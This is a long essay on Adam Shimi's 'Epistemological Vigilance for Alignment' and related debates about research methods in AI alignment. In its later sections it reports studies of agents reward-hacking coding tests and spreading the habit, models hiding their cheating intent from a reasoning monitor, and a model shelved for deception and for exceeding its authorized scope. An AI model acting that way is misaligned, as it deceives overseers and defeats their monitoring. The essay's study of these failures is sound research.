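# Adam Shimi's "Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment" and the epistemic strategies of alignment research

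## Why did Shimi think alignment research had to examine its own methods?

AI alignment is the problem of making advanced AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. Research on it is broadly either applied or conceptual. Applied research builds and tests current machine-learning systems. For example, a team might train a language model in a new way and measure whether it deceives its users less often. Conceptual research works mainly by argument, definition and theory, and much of it concerns systems more capable than any that existed when it was written. Researchers of each kind have often doubted that anyone learns anything from the other.

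Before working on alignment, Adam Shimi did a doctorate in the theory of distributed computing, the study of algorithms that run across many machines at once. He later worked at Conjecture, an AI safety company. In October 2021 he published *On Solving Problems Before They Appear*, an essay arguing that alignment researchers should spell out how their work is supposed to produce knowledge. He then analyzed particular research programs. In June 2022 he published *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (Shimi, 2022), which listed six assumptions that he thought the field had borrowed from ordinary science and engineering without checking them.

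### A cure for a disease that does not exist yet

In 2021, Shimi thought alignment researchers were in roughly the same position as someone who has to cure a disease that has not appeared yet. Such a person has no patients to examine, no samples to study and no way to test a drug. Shimi thought the researchers' position was perhaps worse, since the technology that would cause the problem did not exist either.

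This is a problem for the two ways of learning that people trust most. In science, as Shimi describes it, researchers propose a model, derive a prediction and check it against observations. The check can be very indirect. Astronomers infer a black hole from the light of matter near it, or from the gravitational waves produced when two of them merge. But because black holes exist, astronomers can detect a signal that doesn't fit a wrong theory about them. In 2021 no AI system of the relevant kind existed to test a theory against.

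In Shimi's account, engineering relies on tinkering, in which people try the best solution they have, watch it fail, fix it and try again. Alignment researchers can tinker with a toy version of the problem or with today's models, but they then have to argue that what they learn applies to the real problem. If the real problem is dangerous enough, they may get only one attempt at it.

Shimi argues that the methods of science and engineering normally work so well that people can use them without thinking about why they work, but that alignment researchers can't do this. He doesn't conclude that the methods are useless for alignment. An earlier draft came close to saying that, and he corrected it.

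His name for a way of producing knowledge is an *epistemic strategy*, and one can write such a strategy out as a sequence of steps. "State a model, derive a prediction, look" is one. "Prove that a simpler problem has no solution, then show that the real problem is at least as hard" is another. With the term in hand he made three claims:

1. The strategies of science and engineering do not dominate the others in alignment research.
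2. Since knowledge is so hard to ground in this field, researchers should use every strategy they can get away with.
3. They should make all of these strategies explicit and examine them, the respectable ones included.

The third claim matters most to the argument, because Shimi blamed much of the field's bad arguing on strategies that nobody had stated. Machine-learning engineers assume that any experiment must be useful, and produce work that does nothing for alignment and may make AI systems more capable. Outsiders dismiss a theoretical forum post as stupid because it contains neither data nor a theorem, while theorists dismiss an applied result merely because it used current technology. Both groups object that the method is strange without examining whether it works. Newcomers pick up the vocabulary but still cannot contribute.

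### Three arguments read as theoretical computer science

To show what such an examination would look like, Shimi compared each of three well-known alignment arguments with work in theoretical computer science, the field that studies what computation can do and what resources it requires. He chose that field partly because he was fond of it, and partly because he thought its researchers were unusually good at learning from unpromising sources, including their own failures to prove things.

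**Convergent subgoals.** The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these help with a very wide range of final goals. Alex Turner and colleagues formalized this using Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. They represent a goal as an assignment of rewards to states (or a probability distribution over such assignments) and consider every variant produced by reshuffling which state gets which reward. If the environment has certain symmetries, then for most variants the best course of action includes seeking power.

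A toy case, much simpler than Turner's theorems, illustrates the idea. An agent can switch itself off, which leads to one end state, or stay on and choose among three others. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four end states, and in 18 of them the agent can reach the largest reward only by staying on.

Shimi asks what sort of knowledge this is. Neither Bostrom nor Turner claims that every goal leads to power-seeking, or claims to know how people will actually pick goals for AI systems. Shimi finds the same kind of reasoning in *smoothed analysis*, a technique that Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng invented to explain why the simplex algorithm solves linear programming problems quickly in practice, even though it provably takes exponential time on some inputs. The usual worst-case measure is the maximum running time over all inputs. Spielman and Teng instead averaged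 the running time over small random changes to each input, and took the maximum of those averages. For simplex, that maximum is small.

The terrible inputs for simplex are like a few very high, very thin peaks in a landscape that is flat nearly everywhere. An input slightly off a peak is back on the flat, so in practice nobody encounters a terrible one. For convergent subgoals, the peaks are the goals that do *not* lead to power-seeking. People want to land on these peaks and miss the simplex ones, but in both cases researchers learn from the shape of the landscape that a certain outcome is hard to reach by accident.

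Writing the argument out like this shows where it could fail. Developers might choose goals in a way that aims at the peaks, or they might choose from a smaller region of goals in which the peaks are broad. Shimi suggests testing the second possibility by allowing only small reshufflings instead of all of them.

That last suggestion matters more than he acknowledges, because a goal can be rare without being fragile. In the toy case, a goal that assigns a reward of 10 to the "off" state and 1, 2 and 3 to the others is one of the 6 arrangements in 24 that make the agent switch itself off. The agent still switches itself off if every reward shifts by half a point, but half of the possible swaps between two rewards would keep it on. Whether the peak is thin therefore depends on what counts as a small mistake, and a developer's mistakes in setting a goal may not resemble swaps. Turner's theorems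 count variants, so getting from "few variants" to "hard to hit" requires a further premise about how developers err.

Goodhart's law is the principle that optimizing a proxy hard enough makes it stop tracking the goal it stands for. For example, someone who puts on running shoes only to run could measure their running by how often they put the shoes on. If they then tried to maximize that number, they would spend the day putting the shoes on and taking them off instead of running. Alignment researchers use the law to argue that writing down what people want is hard, because small errors can grow into large ones. A standard objection is that the law presupposes a fixed true objective behind the proxy, while what people want keeps changing.

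Shimi's answer uses the idea of a *reduction*. Problem B reduces to problem A if any solution to A would also give a solution to B, so if B is impossible, A is too. For example, someone who can't run five kilometers can't run a marathon. If aligning AI with changing values is harder than aligning it with fixed ones, then a proof that alignment is difficult for fixed values also applies to changing values, and the critics no longer need to argue about whether true values exist.

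The argument then depends on whether a moving target is harder to hit than a fixed one, which Shimi calls debatable. In one sense it is, because a fixed target is a special case of a moving one, so a method that hits every moving target also hits every fixed one. But people only need a method that works for human values, which change in some particular way, and this reasoning doesn't show that they are harder to hit than a fixed target. A target that drifts towards whatever the system delivers might be fairly easy to hit, though hitting it might not be a good outcome.

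Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that competence and goals are independent, so a very capable system can have almost any goal. He argued that a sufficiently clever machine might well work out what its makers really meant and still not pursue it. This was his reply to people who expect alignment to take care of itself once machines are clever enough to understand us.

Shimi compares the orthogonality thesis to the barriers around P versus NP, the open question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Complexity theorists haven't settled the question, but they have proved that three families of proof technique cannot settle it by themselves. Experts first check whether a new proof attempt gets around these barriers. The orthogonality thesis filters arguments in the same way, because it rules out any argument that infers good goals from competence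 alone.

On this reading, finding exceptions to the literal statement doesn't help a critic. Bostrom grants some himself, such as goals that a system can't have without a minimum of competence. The critic has to show that competence alone suffices. The barrier doesn't block an argument that adds something to competence, such as a claim about what training on human writing does to a model, but that argument has to stand on its own merits. The comparison with the P versus NP barriers makes the thesis look a little stronger than it is, because those barriers are theorems and Bostrom's is only as solid as the philosophical argument for it.

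### Is alignment so unusual?

The first commenter to push back was Adam Shai, an experimental neuroscientist. He wrote that neuroscientists are also unsure what the right questions are. They fumble with simple models, thought experiments and elegant-looking results, and argue over whether any of this helps explain how the brain works. Shimi agreed that most sciences use many more strategies than the textbook one, but he maintained that alignment differs because neuroscientists have brains to look at and because alignment may be urgent. He suggested that a fairer comparison would be trying to cure a human brain disease with access only to the brains of very old species in our evolutionary lineage.

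Shai also wondered whether pure mathematics would be a better model than computer science. Shimi thought not, because pure mathematicians, unlike complexity theorists, don't have to check their abstractions against the world again. Complexity theorists define a "tractable" problem as one solvable in polynomial time because polynomials combine neatly. The definition admits running times with very large exponents, but they accept this because the problems they meet in practice turn out to need an exponent of about three at most. Shimi saw the same sort of compromise between elegance and relevance in alignment.

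In September 2022, a philosopher of science put a similar doubt more strongly on the Effective Altruism Forum. The philosopher argued that people working on a problem tend to think it unique, much as everyone feels that they themselves are unique, and that the feeling might fade once someone compared alignment with episodes from the history of science. Theory came first in most of that history, the philosopher wrote, so theorizing before there is anything to observe is less odd than it looks. But the philosopher names no historical episode to compare with alignment, and also grants that uncertainty is at its highest in AI safety because nobody can observe the technology, which is Shimi's main premise.

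A better candidate came up in the comments on *On Solving Problems Before They Appear*. Someone who had done doctoral work on the very early universe pointed out that cosmologists cannot experiment on it or observe it directly either, and must extrapolate far beyond where their knowledge is reliable. The commenter said that everyone in the field relied on personal intuition and that there were spectacular disagreements about how to apply probability, which the commenter saw very little effort to resolve. If that is right, alignment is not the only field with this problem. But Shimi had said in the essay that he was not claiming alignment was unique, and a second field stuck on unstated intuitions is, if anything, another case to which his third claim applies.

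### Holtman's objection, and the proofs of 2026

Koen Holtman, an independent safety researcher with a background in industry, disputed the account of engineering. He argued that modern engineers use mathematics and materials science to design bridges that will stand, rather than building them by tinkering. He thought alignment researchers treat advanced AI too much like an evolved creature that they must observe, when people will design it and can avoid the parts that are hard to analyze. He recommended formal methods, which Wayne (2019), in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, divides into formal specification, the study of how to write precise and unambiguous requirements, and formal verification, the study of how to prove that something meets them.

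Shimi conceded that the point about bridges was fair, but noted that people built bridges for thousands of years before materials science existed, and that alignment had no such science to calculate with. He was much harsher about formal methods. He had done his doctorate in a formal methods laboratory and considered them irrelevant to alignment, partly because they were too slow. Verifying CompCert, a compiler for the C language, had taken two years. He also considered them too weak, because a proof needs a specification, and he thought writing one for alignment was about as hard as proving that P does not equal NP.

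Holtman replied that he meant the older practice of writing a program and its proof together, so that each line of the proof suggests the next line of the program, rather than verifying finished code. He said researchers could define one useful safety property at a time, without specifying all of human morality at once, and prove that a mechanism has that property no matter which learning algorithm it contains. He thought two years per proof was a short time given the stakes, provided researchers did the work before dangerous systems arrived. Shimi was not persuaded, and said that distributed algorithms are tremendously hard to prove correct even though they are shorter than a student's second programming project.

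Shimi's argument about speed is out of date. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's language model, Claude, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant, checked them. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the output at a billion lines. After these results, there is little force left in arguments based on the two years it took to verify a compiler, or in Shimi's prediction that AI companies would refuse to pay for proofs because of the delay.

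The specifications came from fuzz tests that the libraries already included. Fuzz tests are small programs that run software on large numbers of generated inputs to see if it breaks. Anthropic restated what those tests check as a mathematical property: for any input under 64 MB, on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. Nobody had to write down what any of the libraries is for, so an image decoder that returned the wrong picture could satisfy the property.

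A few weeks later, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) described how Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol. One of these is forward secrecy, which roughly means that a thief who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages. About 6.5 million lines of proof depend on some 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor semantics. The proving agents ran autonomously, while the agent that wrote the specifications worked under human guidance. This division of labor almost exactly matches the distinction between Shimi's two complaints.

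AI systems can also write many specifications, but a checker cannot determine whether a specification matches what anybody meant. In an example from Tolmach and Klaus's *The proof is in the spec* (2026), researchers gave a model the false statement "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" (the right answer is 45) and asked for a formal version. The model declared x to be a natural number. Because no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, the premise can never hold, so the false conclusion has a valid proof. In another test they cite, 89.5% of an agent's formal statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. Tolmach and Klaus work for a firm that sells formal verification, so they have a commercial interest in specifications being the hard part, but the figures come from other people's research. Human review helps only partly, because even experts can miss subtle errors, according to *How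 Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026).

An AI system's alignment is also harder to verify than a software library's correctness. Holtman had argued that machine-learning code is short, a few lines of pseudocode. That is true of the training algorithm, but the behavior people worry about comes from the billions of numbers the algorithm produces. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that existing verification techniques do not readily apply to language models, and instead offers a formal bound on the probability of harmful output. Even that bound requires a way to decide which outputs are harmful. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat to make the point that the nearer a component is to the person, the less anyone can say mathematically about what makes it correct. Alignment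 requires a system to do what people want, which is about as near to the person as a requirement can get.

Still, "irrelevant" was too strong. Crash-freedom is the kind of small, separate property Holtman recommended, and it turned out to be worth proving even without a complete account of what good software is. Later work has also built on his idea of proving things about a mechanism *around* the learning system. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes monitors that check an agent's behavior against temporal logic rules while it runs, taking milliseconds per rule. It also lists translating people's intentions into such rules as an open problem.

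Holtman's program lacks an equivalent of forward secrecy, a property precise enough to prove and close to what people fear. His own list of formal work that had advanced AI safety shows how hard such a property is to find. It includes a 2015 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on corrigibility, the property of letting people correct or shut down a system. Holtman says the paper made useful progress on defining the properties a corrigible agent should have, but reported a failure to design an agent that provably had them.

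## Which six assumptions does "Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment" question, and do they fail?

Holtman and Shimi disagreed about which engineering methods carry over to AI. In his June 2022 post, Shimi approached that question by asking what people assume before they apply any method.

The phrase "epistemological vigilance" in the post's title comes from the French philosopher of science Gaston Bachelard. Pierre Bourdieu, Jean-Claude Chamboredon and Jean-Claude Passeron borrowed it for their book on sociological method, *Le métier de sociologue*. They used it to mean always stating and questioning the assumptions behind one's concepts, models and experiments.

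Sociologists need this habit because the people they study react to them, because they have a social background of their own, and because everybody already has amateur theories about society. Statistics don't remove the problem. A random survey, for example, destroys any information about who knows whom, so it only works if what it measures doesn't depend on those relationships. In another of Shimi's examples, a researcher asks children to sort their games into three categories the researcher chose beforehand, then concludes from the results that the categories are real. But children would probably sort their games into almost any three categories an adult gave them.

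Shimi grants that each of his six assumptions also fails in some other field. He thinks alignment is unique because all six are in doubt at once, which is a stronger claim than he made in 2021.

One reader of Shimi's post couldn't tell at first whether the assumptions belonged to developers, alignment researchers, or the AI systems themselves. After finishing it, the reader worked out that they were the unexamined assumptions of ordinary science, and suggested naming each one after its failure ("unboundedness", "lack of direct access"). Those names would have been clearer, but they would also have presupposed that the assumptions fail.

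### Boundedness

A problem is bounded if its parameters stay within limits that people can estimate. Bridge builders work on bounded problems, since they know roughly what loads and winds to expect. Most cryptographers set a bound by assuming that an attacker can only run polynomial-time computations. Shimi says that none of the cryptographic tools in common use would be secure against an attacker who could run any computation. The one-time pad, an old method, would still be secure, but it needs a fresh random key as long as the message. This rather supports his broader point that removing a bound changes what a workable design looks like.

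The assumption fails in Shimi's old field. In an asynchronous distributed system, messages can take arbitrarily long, so a machine waiting for a reply can't tell whether the other machine has crashed or is just slow. Alignment lacks a useful bound on how much an AI system will be able to figure out and change. The laws of physics set a limit, but it is too loose to help.

Shimi would let researchers find a solution that works without any bound on capabilities, find a real bound that is low enough to be useful, or enforce such a bound. He objects to picking a bound because it makes a proof work and then hoping that it holds.

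A commenter tried the second response, arguing that engineers have already optimized the world a great deal and that it is far from certain that a superintelligence could do things ordinary humans cannot. Another reader replied that if an AI system could discover some weapon and a defense against it in a year or two, it would make no difference that people could eventually do the same in 100 years. The reply makes a convincing case that a useful bound would be one on speed. Whether such a bound exists probably varies by field. AI systems have already cut program verification from years to weeks, but proof checkers return results almost immediately, unlike biology experiments.

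### Direct access and iteration

Researchers have direct access to a phenomenon if they can run experiments on it, as people who study fluids or heat can. Geologists, archaeologists and evolutionary biologists often lack this access because the events they study are in the past. Shimi repeated in 2022 that alignment researchers lacked it too, since nobody had built an artificial general intelligence (AGI) or any other means of optimizing the world as strongly as they feared. Most people in the field accepted this, and some took it as a reason to wait until such systems arrived.

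Waiting only makes sense if people can safely try again after a failure. Shimi calls this assumption iteration, and his example of it working well is the Apollo program. Saturn V engines shook, secondary engines blew up and metal sheets warped under simulated temperature extremes, but engineers kept testing and fixing the parts until they stopped breaking. People trying to prevent nuclear war can't work like that, and Shimi thinks the same is true of anyone running an AI system that could cause a catastrophe before people could interrupt it. They would have to solve the problem before running the system, or find a guarantee that iterating is safe, which he considers almost the same thing.

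Later that month, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano drew a distinction that Shimi's version lacks, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had just published a long list of reasons to expect disaster. Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first *critical* try, but denies that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before it. Researchers can build toy models of alignment failures, and can study in advance how a system might behave well merely to deceive its developers.

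In most fields, failures force people to fix the underlying problem, but Christiano expects companies to be able to sell valuable AI products without having solved alignment. So he thinks researchers will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the biggest questions, and Shimi agrees with him on this point.

If people can iterate on weaker systems, the disagreement shifts to whether the lessons still hold for stronger ones, which depends on Shimi's next assumption.

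### Relaxed ergodicity

In physics, a system is ergodic if following it for a long time gives the same averages as surveying all the states it could be in. Shimi's relaxed version requires only that, for almost every course the system might take, averaging over what it could do now gives a good estimate of what it will do later. Gas in a box satisfies this, so we can predict its pressure without tracking the molecules. Financial markets often don't, because one extreme event can outweigh everything before it.

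Shimi doubts this because strong optimization makes improbable states of the world probable. Suppose an outcome has a probability of 0.001 on each try. Over 1,000 independent tries, the chance that it turns up at least once is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Someone who ran only 100 tries would have about a 90% chance of never seeing it.

If the tries happen one after another, the outcome still occurs in only about one in a thousand. But suppose an AI system generates 1,000 candidate plans and carries out the one with the highest score, and the rare plan scores highest whenever it appears. The system then carries out the rare plan about 63% of the time, or over 99% of the time with 5,000 candidates. The rare plan still makes up about one in a thousand candidates, but that rate is a poor guide to how often the system carries it out.

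Christiano objects that developers train systems continuously as their abilities grow, so nothing in current methods requires a drastic jump from weak to strong. The example partly supports this. A developer who started with 10 candidates and kept doubling would see the rare plan in about 1% of runs, then 2%, then 4%, and would have plenty of warning. The warning fails if a single occurrence is already a disaster, or if the system behaves differently during testing. So a failure of ergodicity is much more dangerous when iteration fails too.

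### Closedness and "Newtonian" response

A phenomenon is closed if people can study it by itself or in a simplified environment. Physicists assume this whenever they isolate one effect in a laboratory. The assumption fails in computer security, where an attacker can recover a secret key by measuring how much power a processor draws, a detail that the mathematical description of the cipher leaves out. Shimi expects a strong optimizer to exploit whatever the researchers' model omits. He thinks theorists take this seriously, but applied researchers do so less often because machine-learning work usually assumes a closed system.

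Shimi called the last assumption "Newtonian," the name he was least happy with. It holds if a system reacts to an intervention in a straightforward way, as a beam does when an engineer computes the forces on it. It fails in cancer treatment, where blocking only some of a tumor's signaling pathways can lead the cancer to adapt and use the others. In alignment, Shimi expects strong optimization to reach the same result by another path when people intervene, and he names deception as one of several ways this could happen.

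Robert Kirk, a commenter, said this seemed to combine two ideas. One is that AI systems and the world around them are complex, so an intervention can have side effects that outweigh the intended effect. The other is that strong optimization will find any path left open, so closing only some paths is useless or worse. Shimi replied that both came down to the belief that one can predict the result of an intervention without understanding the mechanism inside. Kirk suggested calling it "simple dynamics" or "predictable dynamics" instead.

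Kirk's two ideas, complexity and optimization, deserve separate names. Weather is complex but has no goal, so a forecaster's errors can go in any direction, while an optimizer's surprises all tend towards its goal. Better measurement might help with complexity, but a fix that appears to work on an optimizer may just have moved the behavior somewhere that nobody is looking.

### From six assumptions to one problem

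Shimi also describes how the failures make each other worse. Without a bound on what a system can do, researchers can't tell how bad a failed first try would be, which undermines iteration. If they can't iterate, they have to work on the problem before they have access to it. A system that uses overlooked details, or responds to interventions indirectly, has more ways to make improbable outcomes likely.

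Shimi says he wants to keep people from relying on an assumption without noticing, not to argue that alignment is hopeless. He writes that readers needn't accept any of the six failures, and that anyone who thinks an assumption holds should argue for it. A short appendix gives the stronger view of his employer, Conjecture, that all six will break by default, so researchers must either do without them or enforce some version of them. This view needs much more evidence than the post contains. A reader can accept the list as a set of questions and still reject the appendix entirely.

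In July, Shimi condensed the list into a single idea in Conjecture's *Abstracting The Hardness of Alignment* (2022), describing alignment as the problem of dealing with "unbounded atomic optimization". Optimization here means pushing the world towards some set of states, and it is unbounded if its amount is finite but has no known limit. "Atomic" is a term from distributed computing for an operation that other processes can never observe half-finished, and Shimi uses it for optimization that nobody can interrupt in practice. The idea therefore draws mainly on two of the six assumptions, boundedness and iteration.

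An AI system might be uninterruptible because it acts too fast for people to step in. Even a slow one might be uninterruptible if people can't understand what it is doing or can't reach the worldwide agreement needed to stop it. The abstraction also separates AI from other things that people try to align, such as companies and societies. Laws and incentives shape those slowly enough for people to change course, much as cathedral builders could watch for cracks over decades.

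Shimi says that this kind of optimization isn't enough to cause a catastrophe, since the outcome also depends on the goal. His example is the goal of making 20 billion paperclips a year in the United States, about twice the current output. A vast number of possible worlds satisfy that goal, including many that nobody would want. But if the system also has to guarantee the result and maintain it, any extra optimization goes into making the result more certain, and eventually into rearranging whatever might interfere. Bostrom's convergent subgoals then reappear, even though the goal was modest.

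Shimi argues that this mechanism is at least as probable as any of the many disaster scenarios that are instances of it. That is true, but the probability could still be 2% or 90%. He also concedes that the abstraction mostly assumes the problem is hard. If each generation of AI systems is only slightly stronger than the last, people might be able to adapt between generations, and the optimization would no longer be atomic. Shimi calls this wishful thinking, though it is close to what Christiano expected.

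### What the AI systems of 2026 change

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it said "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Writing about access in 2022, Shimi said that nobody had built an AGI and that nobody had any other way of optimizing the world to the worrying degree. OpenAI's slogan contradicts only the first of these claims.

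Researchers now have far more to experiment on. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognizes the test, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

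When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of each other's submissions, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheating submission get accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

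These results count against closedness, because someone who tested the same model by itself would have badly underestimated how often it cheats alongside other agents. But Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes bad behavior that seems to have spread between agents outside such experiments, but notes that those agents may already have been inclined to cheat.

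One can read this as the phenomenon itself, since AI systems knowingly break a rule to get a better score and the habit spreads. One can also read it as a much weaker analogue, since the agents only faked an answer to a programming test and nothing unlikely happened to the world. The second reading is closer to what Shimi wrote, because he worried about the amount of optimization. But the scenarios he had in mind also involve deception and rule-breaking, which researchers mostly had to imagine in 2022. They can now observe both, though not with the amount of optimization that worried him.

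Vaid's results on interventions support Kirk's distinction. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always labeled as rejected, cheated anyway. One possible reason Vaid gives is that the record still showed them working code that passed the test. That is an unexpected side effect, and the agents weren't looking for a way around the reviewer. Warnings from honest teammates had a much more Newtonian effect. With one cheater in view and no accepted label, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But timing mattered. In another experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if it had no label.

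A 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, which Vaid summarizes, is better evidence of an optimizer finding another path. A monitor could detect reward hacking by reading a model's written reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward and trained hard against it, the models kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid their intention to cheat. Training can also have side effects far from its target. Golechha, Black and Bloom's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* followed up an Anthropic result in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated ways.

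The clearest case on iteration is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI planned to launch it in October 2026 but canceled the launch in September. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company found high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the task without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within its authorized scope and one on reporting its own actions. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

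This resembles Apollo, where engineers tested a part, it failed, and they flew a later version. It supports Christiano's narrower point, since people did learn something about alignment from a failure that hurt nobody. But OpenAI could iterate because the failure was harmless and the tests caught it, and neither is guaranteed. A model that was better at deceiving its testers might have passed. Earlier in the year, OpenAI paused the training of new models for two weeks after agents it was testing got into another company's systems, which it learned about only a week after the fact, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra that could block even internal use, so the company already treats running a model internally as a try that might go wrong.

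Shimi had asked for a guarantee that iterating is safe. In *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models* (2025), Adam Kalai, who works on safety at OpenAI, proposes getting a probabilistic guarantee by running a whole training process many times in different simulated worlds and counting how often the resulting model does something that meets a definition of failure set beforehand. People can repeat and learn from even a catastrophe when it is simulated. However, the guarantee is only as good as the match between the simulated worlds and the real one, so the proposal avoids the problem of iteration by relying on closedness.

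## How does Shimi take apart the reasoning of a research program?

The six assumptions are questions to ask of a whole field. For single pieces of research, Shimi tried out a more detailed procedure in several posts after his October 2021 essay. He first states what knowledge the researchers want. He then writes out their reasoning as a sequence of steps and asks how someone could break each one. He compares these steps to the design patterns that programmers collect, which only help people who also know when a pattern fails.

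### John Wentworth's selection theorems

In *Selection Theorems* (2021), the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed looking for theorems about which kinds of agents emerge from natural selection, machine-learning training or market competition. He wanted to know what parts an agent has, how they connect, and how they relate to the cells or circuits that make it up.

Shimi restates such a theorem with a selection pressure and a class of environments as its hypotheses. The conclusion is that an agent must have a certain property to get through the selection. He thought Wentworth's wording hid the fact that the theorist assumes the class of environments.

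The selection pressure can be a mechanism, such as natural selection or gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a neural network's numbers bit by bit to reduce its errors), or a criterion that agents either meet or don't. Coherence theorems use the criterion that nobody can sell the agent a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Someone fails it if they would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains tomorrow, and also 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it stays dry, because a bookmaker can sell them both tickets for $1.20 and pay out exactly $1 whatever the weather. According to the theorems, an agent that meets the criterion acts as if it had consistent probabilities and maximized expected utility. The theorems don't include a process that removes exploitable agents, so anyone applying them has to supply one, such as evolution weeding out animals that waste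 food.

The bookmaker also illustrates a tradeoff in choosing environments. The proof requires that every possible flaw be punished, so it helps to assume a bookmaker for every inconsistency. But anyone who applies the theorem must then show that all those bookmakers exist in the real world, and most people with inconsistent beliefs about the weather never meet one. Shimi therefore recommends the smallest class of environments that still makes the proof work. He also warns that theorists tend to find a criterion by working backwards from the property they hope to prove, which makes it easy to include the conclusion in the hypotheses.

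Coherence theorems give only behavioral constraints, meaning conclusions about what a selected agent does or can do. Wentworth wants structural constraints, about how the agent is built inside, for example that it has a separate model of the world. Shimi saw why. Researchers who knew how a future system would work could recover some of the advantages of ordinary engineering before the system existed. But training might always stumble on some odd agent without the structure, so he thinks a structural theorem can only be about most selected agents. He lists four ways to argue for one:

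- The selection process finds agents with the structure more easily.
- Agents with the structure are a majority of those that pass.
- They are easier to sample from the set of agents that pass.
- Under some specific way of sampling, nearly every agent drawn has the structure.

A majority isn't enough, because training can favor the minority. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 different agents would pass training and 900 of them have a separate world model. Training starts from a random network and moves downhill to whichever passing agent lies that way, so it needn't be equally likely to reach each one. If each of the 100 agents without a separate world model lies downhill from 50 times as many starting points as each of the other 900, training ends at one of those 100 about 85% of the time (5,000 chances in 5,900). Turner's power-seeking theorems have a similar gap.

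Even with a sound proof and a real selection process, someone has to work out what the conclusion means in an actual system. If a theorem implies that a trained network has a world model, for example, they have to work out which of the network's billions of numbers make up that model. Shimi believes that most applications of theorems to the real world go wrong at this step. He had taken the step himself but couldn't write down a way to check it, and left that as an open problem.

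### The world-model theorem of 2025

A reviewer of Wentworth's post a couple of years later liked it but had seen little research on selection theorems since. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) then proved that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment.

Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. The selection criterion is competence, which means that for every goal with up to n sub-goals in a row, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The failure rate δ is 0 for a perfect agent.

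The proof gives the agent either-or goals. For example, a robot has a sticky button that opens a door with some unknown probability P. Its goal is to press the button 100 times and have the door open *either* at most k times *or* more than k times, and it must commit to one of these with its first move. When k is 90, a capable robot chooses "at most", and when k is 20, it chooses "more than". If it switches at around k = 70, P must be about 0.7, so we can infer P from the robot's choices without watching the door.

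Richens and colleagues prove that the error in an estimate of this kind is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and a perfect agent that can handle 101 sub-goals, the limit is about 0.07. An agent that succeeds only half as often as it could (δ = 0.5) still has a limit of 0.10. For an event with P = 0.001, the perfect agent's limit is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability. So an agent can pass this test while being badly wrong about rare events, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. This matters for alignment because Shimi worried that strong optimization makes rare outcomes common. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results needs no world model.

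The claim that the agent "contains" a model is, in Wentworth's terms, a behavioral constraint rather than a structural one. The proof uses only the agent's policy, meaning the action it takes for each goal and history. Two agents that always act alike therefore "contain" the same model, even if one is a gigantic lookup table. Richens and colleagues state clearly that they have not shown that the agent uses the model to plan. The 2025 theorem fails two tests that Wentworth set in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), where he said he would give no credit for behavioral equivalence or for a proof that assumes an environment without hidden states.

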